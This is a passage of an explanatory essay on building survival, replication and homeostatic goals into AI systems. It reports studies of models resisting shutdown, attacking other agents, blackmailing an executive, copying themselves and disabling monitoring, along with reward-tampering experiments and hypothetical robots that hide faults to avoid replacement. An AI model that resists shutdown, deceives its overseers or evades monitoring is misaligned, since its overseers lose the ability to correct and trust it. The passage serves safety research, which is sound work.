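The measure of similarity also gives weight to strangers. Two random genomes made of two-valued genes match at about half their positions, so a stranger counts for about half as much as a clone. With ten possible values per gene, a stranger would count for a tenth. Biologists avoid this by measuring relatedness against the population average. Here, the designer sets how much strangers matter by choosing how many values a gene can take, perhaps without noticing.

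Genetic similarity need not divide agents into teams. Rosseau and colleagues imagine a type A that shares 60% of its genes with types B and C, which share only 20% with each other. If food is short and helping is worthwhile only above 50% similarity, B and C will fight while A stays on good terms with both. A might mediate, or it might help one exterminate the other, because the longevity reward gives A 1.6 if one of them survives and only 1 if they destroy each other.

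### What counts as a copy?

A simulated agent has a genome because a programmer gave it one. A language model, or a delivery robot that runs on one, has no obvious equivalent. The designer of a fitness reward would have to choose what to count, and there are at least four candidates:

- An instance is one running copy of the program, with its own memory of the present task.
- The weights are the file of numbers that training produced, which thousands of instances may share.
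- A lineage is a series of versions, each developed from the one before.
- A persona is the character that users recognise, with its name, manner and apparent values.

Suppose the company has 1,000 robots that run version 5 of its software. It can build 200 more of them, or it can spend the money on version 6, which will replace version 5 on every robot and probably lead to the sale of another 2,000. It asks the robots to report how well version 5 works. Version 6 would reduce the number of copies of version 5's weights from 1,000 to zero, so a robot that wants to maximise copies of its weights has a reason to hide version 5's faults. If it wants its lineage to succeed instead, it has a reason to report every fault. A robot that valued its persona would want to know whether version 6 will keep its name and manner. One that valued its own running instance might object to a routine restart.

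Biology doesn't settle whether a new version of an AI system is the same individual as the old version or its descendant. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes present AI systems as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, and the improvements carry over, but nothing reproduces in the Darwinian sense. On this view, version 6 is the same individual as version 5. Hendrycks, who applies Lewontin's conditions to software, would treat version 6 as a descendant. Rainey expects the line between evolution and design to stay blurred for artefacts, which makes it unclear what would count as their reproduction.

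The unit can also change over time. Rainey gives the example of a contagious dog cancer that began as one animal's cells and became a separate lineage that spreads from dog to dog. He also imagines a business whose routines, training methods and decisions are encoded in an AI system. If people copied that system into new firms, the firms would resemble their parent, and competition could start to favour whichever combination of business and AI produced the most offspring. A robot that measured fitness by counting only robots would leave these combinations out.

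After choosing a unit, the designer must decide how much it can change and still count as the same unit. Comparing weights position by position works badly for neural networks. A little more training may change nearly every weight slightly and leave the behaviour almost the same, so almost none of the weights would match exactly. Reordering the neurons inside a network, along with their connections, moves the weights to different positions without changing what the network does. Comparing behaviour instead would require a list of the situations that matter.

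If each update replaces 5% of whatever remains of the original system, every version is 95% the same as the one before, but only 36% of the original is left after 20 updates. A system that compared each version with its predecessor might accept all 20. One that compared them with the original, and required at least 90% of it to remain, might resist after the third update. It would have a reason to resist the first if it could foresee the later updates.

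A designer would also have to define what it means for software to be alive. Rosseau and colleagues define fitness as the stability of a pattern of information, so a diamond is very fit. Their longevity reward counts only living agents, but it is unclear whether a file of weights on a disconnected drive is alive. If such a file counts as alive, the safest way to earn the reward may be to store a few copies in different vaults and do nothing else.

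### Number, share or growth

The rewards above all measure absolute success, but the designer could reward relative success instead. Suppose a robot's design and a rival design each have 100 copies. By sharing a repair method, the robot can add 20 copies of its own design and 60 of its rival's. By spreading a software fault, it can destroy 10 of its own and 50 of its rival's. Sharing the method leaves its design with 120 copies, or 43% of the total, while spreading the fault leaves it with 90 copies, or 64%. A robot that maximises its number of copies will share the method, and one that maximises its proportion of the total will spread the fault.

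Expected numbers can also mislead, because they can grow even as extinction becomes almost certain. Suppose a design has 10 copies and repeatedly stakes all of them on a gamble with an even chance of tripling their number or destroying them all. Each gamble raises the expected number by half. After ten gambles, the expected number is about 577, but the chance that any copies exist is less than one in a thousand.

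Abrantes and colleagues suggest instead using the logarithm of the ratio of the current kinship count to the previous one as the reward for cases like this. They call it the Kelly reward, after a betting strategy that maximises the long-run growth of a gambler's wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with this reward would refuse any bet that might wipe out its genes. They had not tested the reward when they proposed it.

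Hamidi and Deacon apply their doubts about a single reward to persistence as well as bodily needs, and regard both as thresholds to meet. Nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers, so a single scale that ranks every outcome adds something that nature lacks. This counts against calling such a reward a faithful copy of evolution. But an engineer can't easily avoid the problem by rewarding a threshold. A robot that got one point for every day on which at least 100 copies existed would still have reason to make the chance of falling below 100 as small as possible, and it might build 1,000 copies to be safe.

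### Over what period?

The combined reward and the replication reward can rank the same two plans in opposite order, although the replication reward is only the step-by-step change in the combined reward. Suppose an agent and its clones number 10, and the agent survives the next three steps. It can keep the number at 10, or it can breed so fast that the number rises to 20, then 30, then crashes to 5 because the food has run out. Over the three steps, the combined reward totals 30 for the steady plan and 55 for the boom and crash. The replication reward totals the final number minus the first, which is 0 for the steady plan and −5 for the boom and crash.

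Discounting has a similar effect. Yoshida's agent learned with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a danger 50 steps away counted about 8% as much as an immediate one. If the delivery company used a factor of 0.9 per month, losing 500 robots five years from now would matter less to a robot than losing one today. The robot might then win orders now with promises that would ruin the company later. A factor closer to 1 makes the distant future count for more, but the agent then has to predict that future from little experience.

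Natural selection has no such setting, because it has no foresight. As the dispute over Cannell's argument showed, a gene can spread while it shrinks the population. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection drives a whole population extinct in this way. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain that a species' traits affect how its population grows and shrinks, so an evolving trait can reach a point beyond which no stable population is possible.

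*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) shows how this happens in a model of consumers that live on a resource such as a prey species. The resource breeds poorly when it is rare, so it dies out if its population falls too low. A consumer's growth rate is its harvesting intensity times the amount of resource, minus its death rate. A consumer that harvests slightly more intensively than the others always leaves more offspring, so more intensive harvesting spreads and the resource becomes scarcer. At first, both populations still settle at stable levels, but when harvesting intensity passes a threshold, both suddenly go extinct.

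Biologists had thought this could happen only when selection did not maximise any single measure of fitness. Parvinen and Dieckmann found a counterexample by removing direct competition between consumers from their model. Selection then maximises a single quantity, harvesting intensity, but the two populations begin to oscillate, and the oscillations drive both to extinction. So a designer who found a quantity that selection reliably increased would still not know that the population was safe. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* adds that a population can collapse suddenly even after evolution has gradually improved its viability.

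Software could follow the same path. Suppose 50 copies of a program share a server that crashes and loses them all if its load exceeds 90 units. An ordinary copy uses one unit. A faster variant uses two, and it replaces one ordinary copy each day because users prefer it. After 40 days, the variant makes up 80% of the copies and the load is exactly 90 units. The next day, its share reaches 82% and the server crashes. A reward based on the variant's share of the copies would have risen every day until the crash.

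Here a reward can do better than selection, because a learner that values the number of copies alive next month has a reason to stop at 40. But if two greedy variants compete for the last few units, neither can prevent the crash by stopping alone, and one that stops may fall behind the other before the crash. In that case, a longer horizon is enough only if there is also some way to make both stop.

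### The weight of a human

Humans have no simulated genes, so the kinship and similarity formulas give them a weight of zero. If a human joined A, B and C, A's combined reward would still be 2. If the human then died, A's replication reward for that step would be 0. Rosseau and colleagues expect that as long as resources are plentiful, agents will be indifferent to others that share none of their genes.

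A weight of zero is more dangerous when resources are scarce. Electricity that heats someone's home could run another copy of the agent, which would add a point at every step, and the person's loss would subtract nothing. The five founders in the world of Abrantes and colleagues gave each other zero weight and competed for scarce resources, and they learned to attack on sight. People might be safer, but only while they were useful, for instance because they repaired the machines.

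A designer could assign humans a genome that partly matches the agent's. But with a similarity of 0.5, the agent would gain half a point per step whenever it replaced a person with a copy of itself. With a similarity of 1, a person would count for as much as a copy, but copies would probably take far fewer resources to make and maintain. The reward also wouldn't depend on how people lived, so the agent would earn as much from someone it kept alive in a locked room as from someone who was free.

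## What would a survival goal do to an AI's response to shutdown?

A delivery robot that values only its deliveries and one that also values its own existence might behave identically for years, until an engineer came to switch them off. Researchers disagree about how much a survival goal would increase resistance to shutdown, because some expect a capable machine to resist even without one.

### Two opposing claims

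In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), AI researcher Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals survival instincts. LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems did not evolve this way and needed no such instincts, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

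The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued the opposite in a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play when it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the robot would have reason to copy itself to other places, and even to kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. He expects a machine to act on these tendencies, which he calls drives, unless something explicitly contradicts them.

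Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. In an online exchange with LeCun and Zador, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a simple Markov decision process in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. The best policy is to press it, however unlikely the person is to interfere. This follows mathematically, but only because there is no penalty for pressing the button.

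An AI can lack a survival instinct, as LeCun and Zador say, and still have an instrumental reason to keep running. LeCun replied to Russell that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on and you can turn it off. He also thinks that designers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, and that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones. Zador added that any robot that isn't all-powerful risks retaliation if it attacks people.

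Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. He pointed to Facebook, which by LeCun's account had once maximised clicks and later stopped. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting an AI's values right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

### What a survival goal adds

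Suppose a robot assigns a value of 10 to delivering a parcel and −1 to resisting shutdown. If an engineer comes to switch it off after the delivery, it has nothing to gain by staying on, so it complies. A second robot has the same values but also assigns 2 to each further period of its existence. If resisting would let it run for five more periods, the net value of resisting is 5 × 2 − 1 = 9, so it resists even though it has no work left.

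If the engineer comes before the delivery, both robots resist. The first gains 10 − 1 = 9 and the second gains 19. LeCun's reply about the coffee therefore doesn't cover an unfinished task, and Russell's argument doesn't cover a finished one. The robots also come apart in two other situations:

| Situation | Gain from resisting, task only | Gain from resisting, task and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
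| Parcel not delivered | 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| Parcel not delivered, but another robot will deliver it | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Parcel not delivered, and resisting costs 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 20 − 12 = 8 |

The third row matters most in practice because companies routinely replace machines. Many robots never finish their work, since new parcels arrive every day, so the first robot could have a reason to keep running for years. But it has no reason to object to a replacement that delivers parcels at least as well, whereas the second robot objects however good its replacement is.

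A survival goal also weakens the safeguards LeCun has in mind. Suppose the engineers add a penalty of 15 for resisting. The first robot will then accept shutdown in every row of the table. The second will still resist when its parcel is undelivered, because resisting still gains it 19 − 15 = 4. A penalty of 20 would stop it, but not if it expected to run for 50 more periods instead of five, because resisting would then gain it 109 before the penalty. The engineers would have to raise the penalty whenever they extended the robot's working life. If the robot discounted the future by 10% per period, even endless existence would be worth only 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to it, and any penalty above 29 would be enough. Without discounting, no finite penalty would be enough for a robot that could run forever.

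*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will prevent anyone from pressing the button, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will get it pressed. A survival goal pushes the agent towards preferring to stay on in nearly every situation.

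The result also rules out making a machine dislike existing as a simple remedy. If a robot valued delivering a parcel at 10 and each further period of existence at −3, then with five periods left, staying on would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. The robot would therefore try to get itself switched off, leaving the parcel undelivered.

Thorstad suggests a way around the problem with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. He says the natural way to explain this is to distinguish conditional from unconditional preferences. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but can still prefer to drop it when Thorstad asks. A robot could similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asked it to stop. A survival goal would compete with the preference to stop each time someone asked.

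A robot that valued its own survival would be less useful even if it never resisted shutdown. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot. He said they probably couldn't send it to Mars, because it would find the trip too risky and tell them to go instead.

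### How often would other goals lead to resistance?

Omohundro and Russell show that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without a survival goal, but they don't show how often this reason would prevail. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the 2019 exchange discussed the probability that seeking power is the best policy, given the environment and our beliefs about the agent's objective.

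Thorstad points out that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may serve one of these goals and harm another, so we can't predict what the AI will do without knowing how it weighs them. He also notes that a catastrophe for humanity would make many goals harder to achieve, so an AI that would cause such a catastrophe by staying on might have strong reasons of its own to accept shutdown.

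Other results are mixed. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow finds that agents tend to favour preserving their desires and keeping more choices open, but concludes that we shouldn't think an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He thinks the claim may predict little in general, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

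These doubts all concern whether an AI with some other goal would come to seek self-preservation. They don't apply to a machine whose engineers gave it survival as a terminal goal, because it would seek self-preservation by design.

### Experiments with current models

Some language models in recent experiments acted as if they had a survival goal, although nobody had explicitly given them one. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for food. Each agent lost 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed still, gained 50 from a food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions included these rules but no goal.

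To test behaviour under scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash each attacked in 50%. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Claude-3.5-Haiku never attacked, and Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's to zero, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50%.

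In another test, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe. In the other it led through poison, and the instructions warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die. The table gives the share of trials in which each model carried out the instruction:

| Model | Safe route | Poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% |
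| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of survival instincts in these results, but the experiments are small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so a single trial could change a result by almost 17 percentage points. Their claim that larger models are more aggressive also fits poorly with the results for GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4, which never attacked and always crossed the poison.

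Refusing to cross the poison doesn't necessarily show a wish to live, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. The three models that always complied advanced about 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison stopped them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had little reason to set out.

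Thorstad describes a more direct test of shutdown by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers asked them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

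Sources differ on how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown under the strongest instruction. Thorstad reports that it resisted in 2% of trials after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports a rate of about 90% despite a strengthened instruction.

Chin also describes a study in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested sixteen models from several developers, each working inside a simulated company's email system. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for it to achieve its assigned goal. Several models tried to blackmail the executive. A direct instruction against blackmail made it less common but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour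 in real use, and Chin reports that its more recent models score at or near zero on the same test.

In tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself about 2% of the time when it had a strongly worded goal and read that the company would soon replace it. It also tried to disable its monitoring system in about 5% of tests, but in less than 1% when the researchers left out the strong wording.

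In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in AI and rated how well each one measured what it claimed to measure. They call the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about how more capable ones would behave.

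### What explains the behaviour?

A model that continues with its maths problems instead of shutting down might be reasoning that it can't finish them once it is off. It might also be imitating the way people write about death, playing a character suggested by the scenario, or misreading confusing instructions. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) points out that agents can behave in much the same way whether they want to survive for its own sake or need to survive to complete a task. Altman reports a method that tells the two apart perfectly, but he tested it on simple grid-world agents whose objectives he already knew.

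Instrumental reasoning fits the shutdown experiment well, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and then interrupted it. It also explains why the goal's wording made such a difference to o1. According to Quanta Magazine, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals we give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't work this way, and that someone fetching you a coffee doesn't start by gathering resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

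Confusing instructions probably also account for part of the result. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when DeepMind researchers told them exactly how to comply. They also didn't resist when the researchers explained that they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. This is close to the third row of the first table, where a robot that valued its own survival would still resist. The lack of resistance therefore counts against a strong survival goal in those models, although they may have just obeyed a clearer request.

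Some findings point the other way. Chin reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted more when they learned they would never run again. This could be instrumental reasoning, if the models inferred that their work would stay unfinished, or imitation of people, who fear a permanent end more than a temporary one. Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation, because models learn from human text full of reasoning about survival. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests models on 1,000 cases involving threats such as dismissal or shutdown, and links their misconduct to a self-preservation trait that the researchers could identify inside the models.

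Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the grid world had all learned from large amounts of human writing, yet their attack rates ranged from zero to 83.3%. Their later training must have mattered too. Palisade's researchers suggest that training on maths and programming may teach models to get around obstacles, because it mainly rewards correct final answers. A model could then treat a shutdown as another obstacle without having thought about its own future.

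Role-play would explain why one sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much. An example prompt from the grid-world study lists the agent's parent and descendants and asks for its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages a model to act like a living creature. Masumori and Ikegami conclude instead that GPT-4o's attacks may have been serious, because it stopped attacking when it thought it was playing a game. Similarly, Claude attempted blackmail more often in Anthropic's study when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. But a model can also play a character who takes the danger seriously, so neither finding rules out role-play.

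The right remedy depends on why the model resisted shutdown. Clearer instructions help if it was confused, and different training data may help if it was imitating people. The behaviour can be harmful whatever its cause. Mitchell, who doubts that current systems want anything, still warns that a model with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage while role-playing.

### Designing machines without a survival goal

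Some researchers want AIs to have no survival goal. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry writes that AIs should never resist being switched off and shouldn't have "even a hint of a self-preservation instinct". He compares such AIs to a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to diners. Real cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. If a survival goal is anywhere near as hard to remove from a machine, it would be much safer never to put it in.

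Anthropic tried to train such attitudes out of its models in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the model suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The researchers collected pairs of answers to similar questions, and a second model chose the better answer in each pair according to written principles. They then used these choices to train a third model to score answers.

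Kundu and colleagues trained a scoring model to mark down stated desires for self-preservation, self-replication and power. A version based on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity did almost as well. They used that version's scores as the reward for training a chatbot, which became much less likely to express such desires. They stress that they studied what models say and don't assume that the models have desires. A model could stop talking about survival and still act to protect itself when it has a task and the means to protect itself.

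Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes a stricter target. Take two situations, s and s′, that differ only in whether the AI is running. If U is the AI's utility and G measures how well it achieves its goal, the AI is indifferent to its own existence when

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Under this test, an AI may value its continued operation only for what it contributes to the goal. Staying on after the delivery contributes nothing, so the AI should value it at 0. The robot that values only deliveries does so and passes, but the robot that values each period of operation at 2 fails because it values five more periods at 10.

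But before the delivery, both sides equal 10 for the first robot, so it meets Mao's definition and still resists the engineer. Mao therefore adds a constraint that would keep the AI from treating its own existence as something it can change in its plans. However, a delivery robot has to plan around its own operation, for example by reaching a charger before its battery runs out. The constraint would have to allow this and still prevent the robot from driving away from the engineer.

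Mao also acknowledges that training might suppress a wish to continue without removing it, and he expects such a hidden wish to become more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. He adds that an indifferent AI could still deceive people to achieve its other goals. In his experiments, he scored the wording of 600 texts by six model variants and found that further training on 500 examples made a model write about its own end with more acceptance. The experiments didn't test whether a model accepts shutdown.

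*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem by building an AI that doesn't pursue goals in the world. This "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate how likely various answers are, without acting on them. It couldn't deliver parcels, but it could check a delivery robot's plans and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues recognise that goal-directed behaviour might emerge anyway, so one of their precautions is to have the AI make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that it can't gain anything by influencing the outcome.

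## Are bounded needs or parental care safer borrowings from biology?

A designer who rejects survival and reproduction as goals can still borrow other goals from animals. Animals keep themselves fed, warm and rested, and many look after their young. Some researchers hope a machine built around bodily needs would want only a limited amount of anything. Others hope a machine could care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

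### Machines with vulnerable bodies

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed "feeling machines", soft-bodied robots that would regulate their internal state as living things do. Yoshida and Man (2024) developed the idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, where they call a body vulnerable if its condition affects its ability to look after itself. A delivery robot with an overheated motor, for example, moves slowly and so takes longer to reach the shade. Its temperature affects everything it does next, whereas a score in a game matters only because an engineer chose to reward it.

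*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that vulnerability can lead a machine to care for others. A mortal agent must keep acting to maintain itself, or it will drift towards a breakdown it can't recover from. It can't foresee every danger, so over a long life it does best by keeping many options open and under its control, which the paper calls empowerment. Other agents can widen its options by sharing resources and information, or narrow them by competing. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to keep its partners able to act. It may even come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

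This kind of care lasts only as long as the agent needs its partners. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect cooperation when agents depend on each other enough, and they grant that agents sometimes gain in the short term by restricting others. A superintelligence that could repair its own hardware and run its own power stations would have little need for people. Under this argument, the machine would also have a drive to preserve itself, which would give it more reason to resist shutdown.

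### Why the total reward is bounded

A more modest hope is that needs are safer than open-ended goals because an agent can satisfy them. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the usual way of turning needs into a reward, which researchers call homeostatic reinforcement learning. It starts from a drive, D, which measures how far the agent's internal state is from its set values. D is lowest at the set values, where we can take it to be zero, and grows with distance from them. At each step the agent receives

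reward = β × (D now − D next),

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. A hungry agent gets a positive reward for eating. An agent that is already full gets a negative reward for the same meal, because the meal takes it past its set value.

Suppose a robot's set value is a 60% battery, D is the distance from 60, and β is 1. The robot starts the day at 40%:

| What the robot does | D now | D next | Reward |
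|---|---|---|---|
| Charges to 60% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Works until the battery is at 45% | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Charges to 60% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Works until the battery is at 55% | 15 − 15 = 0 | 5 | −5 |

The total is 15, which is D at the start minus D at the end (20 − 5). The changes in between cancel out because each step begins where the last one finished. In general, the undiscounted rewards in an episode add up to β × (D at start − D at end). D can't fall below zero, so this robot can't earn more than 20 in a day, however often it recharges. If its engineers had instead given it a point for every percentage point it charged, it would have earned 35 and could have earned more by draining its battery on purpose.

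Because of this cancelling, a robot that sits at 40% all day and charges to 60% at the last moment earns 20, as much as one that charges at once and stays there. Discounting removes the tie. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, relief worth 20 now is worth only about 7 if the robot waits ten steps for it. Yoshida and colleagues note that discounting is required for the proof that maximising this reward keeps an agent near its set values. The ceiling on the total still holds with discounting.

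However, limiting an agent's reward doesn't limit the effort it puts into getting that reward. Homeostatic agents can learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation in the review, an animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold learns to start shivering at the bell. A robot that anticipated power cuts in the same way might fill a warehouse with spare batteries, since each extra battery would slightly reduce the chance of a large drive later.

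### Does the bound keep an agent on its task?

Metoyer (2026) writes in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that some researchers have proposed bounded, homeostatic objectives as safer targets because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Metoyer tested whether the bound also stops a learner from exploiting the reward, and distinguished two kinds of exploitation. An agent farms the reward if it repeats a rewarded act to no purpose, such as dropping a key and picking it up again. In these experiments, it wireheads if it directly resets the needs from which the program calculates its reward.

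In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It earns up to 1 point for succeeding, and more the sooner it finishes. It also has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking things up and opening or closing doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows a little at every step. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent can earn at most 0.75 from relieving its needs in one episode.

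For some agents, Metoyer turned an action that normally does nothing into a button that sets all three needs to zero. Agents without the button learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs, compared with 2 of 80 for agents with it. In a second task, which requires fetching a key, unlocking a door and picking up a ball, the button reduced successes from 20 of 20 to none.

The agents could earn more reward by completing the task than by abandoning it. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that, where the button was available, an agent could always solve the task and earn at least 1.46. On the best routes Metoyer found, the agent pressed the button once or twice on the way to the goal. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, they typically earned only about 0.7.

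So the bound did not stop the learner from satisfying its needs without doing the task. The agents' choices stayed close to random throughout training, so "wireheading", which suggests that they preferred the button to the task, isn't quite accurate. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the button on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it less often than that when their needs grew slowly, and more often when their needs grew faster. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, and that their rate of pressing adjusted to how fast their needs grew.

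Metoyer's explanation is that the button made random behaviour too comfortable, but the experiments did not test this. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and gets it most of the possible relief. Each press also brings an immediate reward, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare, so the goal may have had little effect on what the agents learned. In 79 of the 80 runs with the button, the agents reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but in most runs they never learned to reach it reliably.

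In one setting, agents with no needs learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs but no button learned it in all 20, and agents with both learned it in only one. The needs therefore helped only when the agent had no button to satisfy them itself. Even without the button, most of the help seems to have come from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps in the task. Agents whose needs never grew learned about as fast as agents whose needs kept growing, although Metoyer had predicted that growing needs would speed up learning.

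Charging for the button restored the task:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had expected only about three successes with a penalty of 0.1, so the penalty worked much better than predicted. It is harder to apply outside a simulation, because engineers can penalize only the tampering they can detect, and they must also prevent the agent from tampering with the penalty itself.

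Agents without the button sometimes farmed their needs. In DoorKey, farming never occurred when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but it occurred in 9 of 20 runs at 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30. The farming agents Metoyer replayed also lost more reward than they gained, because handling the key over and over kept one need low while the others rose almost to their maximum. Farming disappeared when Metoyer switched off a common adjustment that rescales the learner's feedback within each batch, and it never persisted in the second task.

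One comparison does support bounded rewards. With the same adjustment off, Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus for each event, such as picking up the key, with no limit on the total. They farmed the bonus in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. Agents with bounded needs never farmed under those conditions. So a bound can remove one incentive to farm, but a learner may still get stuck on behaviour that its reward doesn't favour.

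The experiments used small tasks and a single learning algorithm, and Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random exploration. That setting could matter a great deal when the agents' behaviour is nearly random. A more capable learner might have found the better plan of pressing the button once and then doing the task.

A vulnerable body might also discourage an agent from resetting its needs, which did the agent no harm in DoorKey. A robot that reset its battery gauge without charging would soon stop moving, so it would have a reason to keep the gauge accurate. But this protection covers only the needs of the body. If engineers gave the robot an artificial need to deliver parcels, it could reset that need and keep working without delivering any.

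### Making one agent's need part of another's drive

A robot's need to stay charged and cool gives it no direct reason to help anyone else. Yoshida and Man tested what would give an agent such a reason, using a simulation inspired by capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has access to food, and its partner doesn't. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The possessor chooses at every step whether to eat or to pass food to its partner. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

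In some versions the possessor can see its partner's energy. In others its drive also includes its partner's:

D = D of possessor + w × D of partner,

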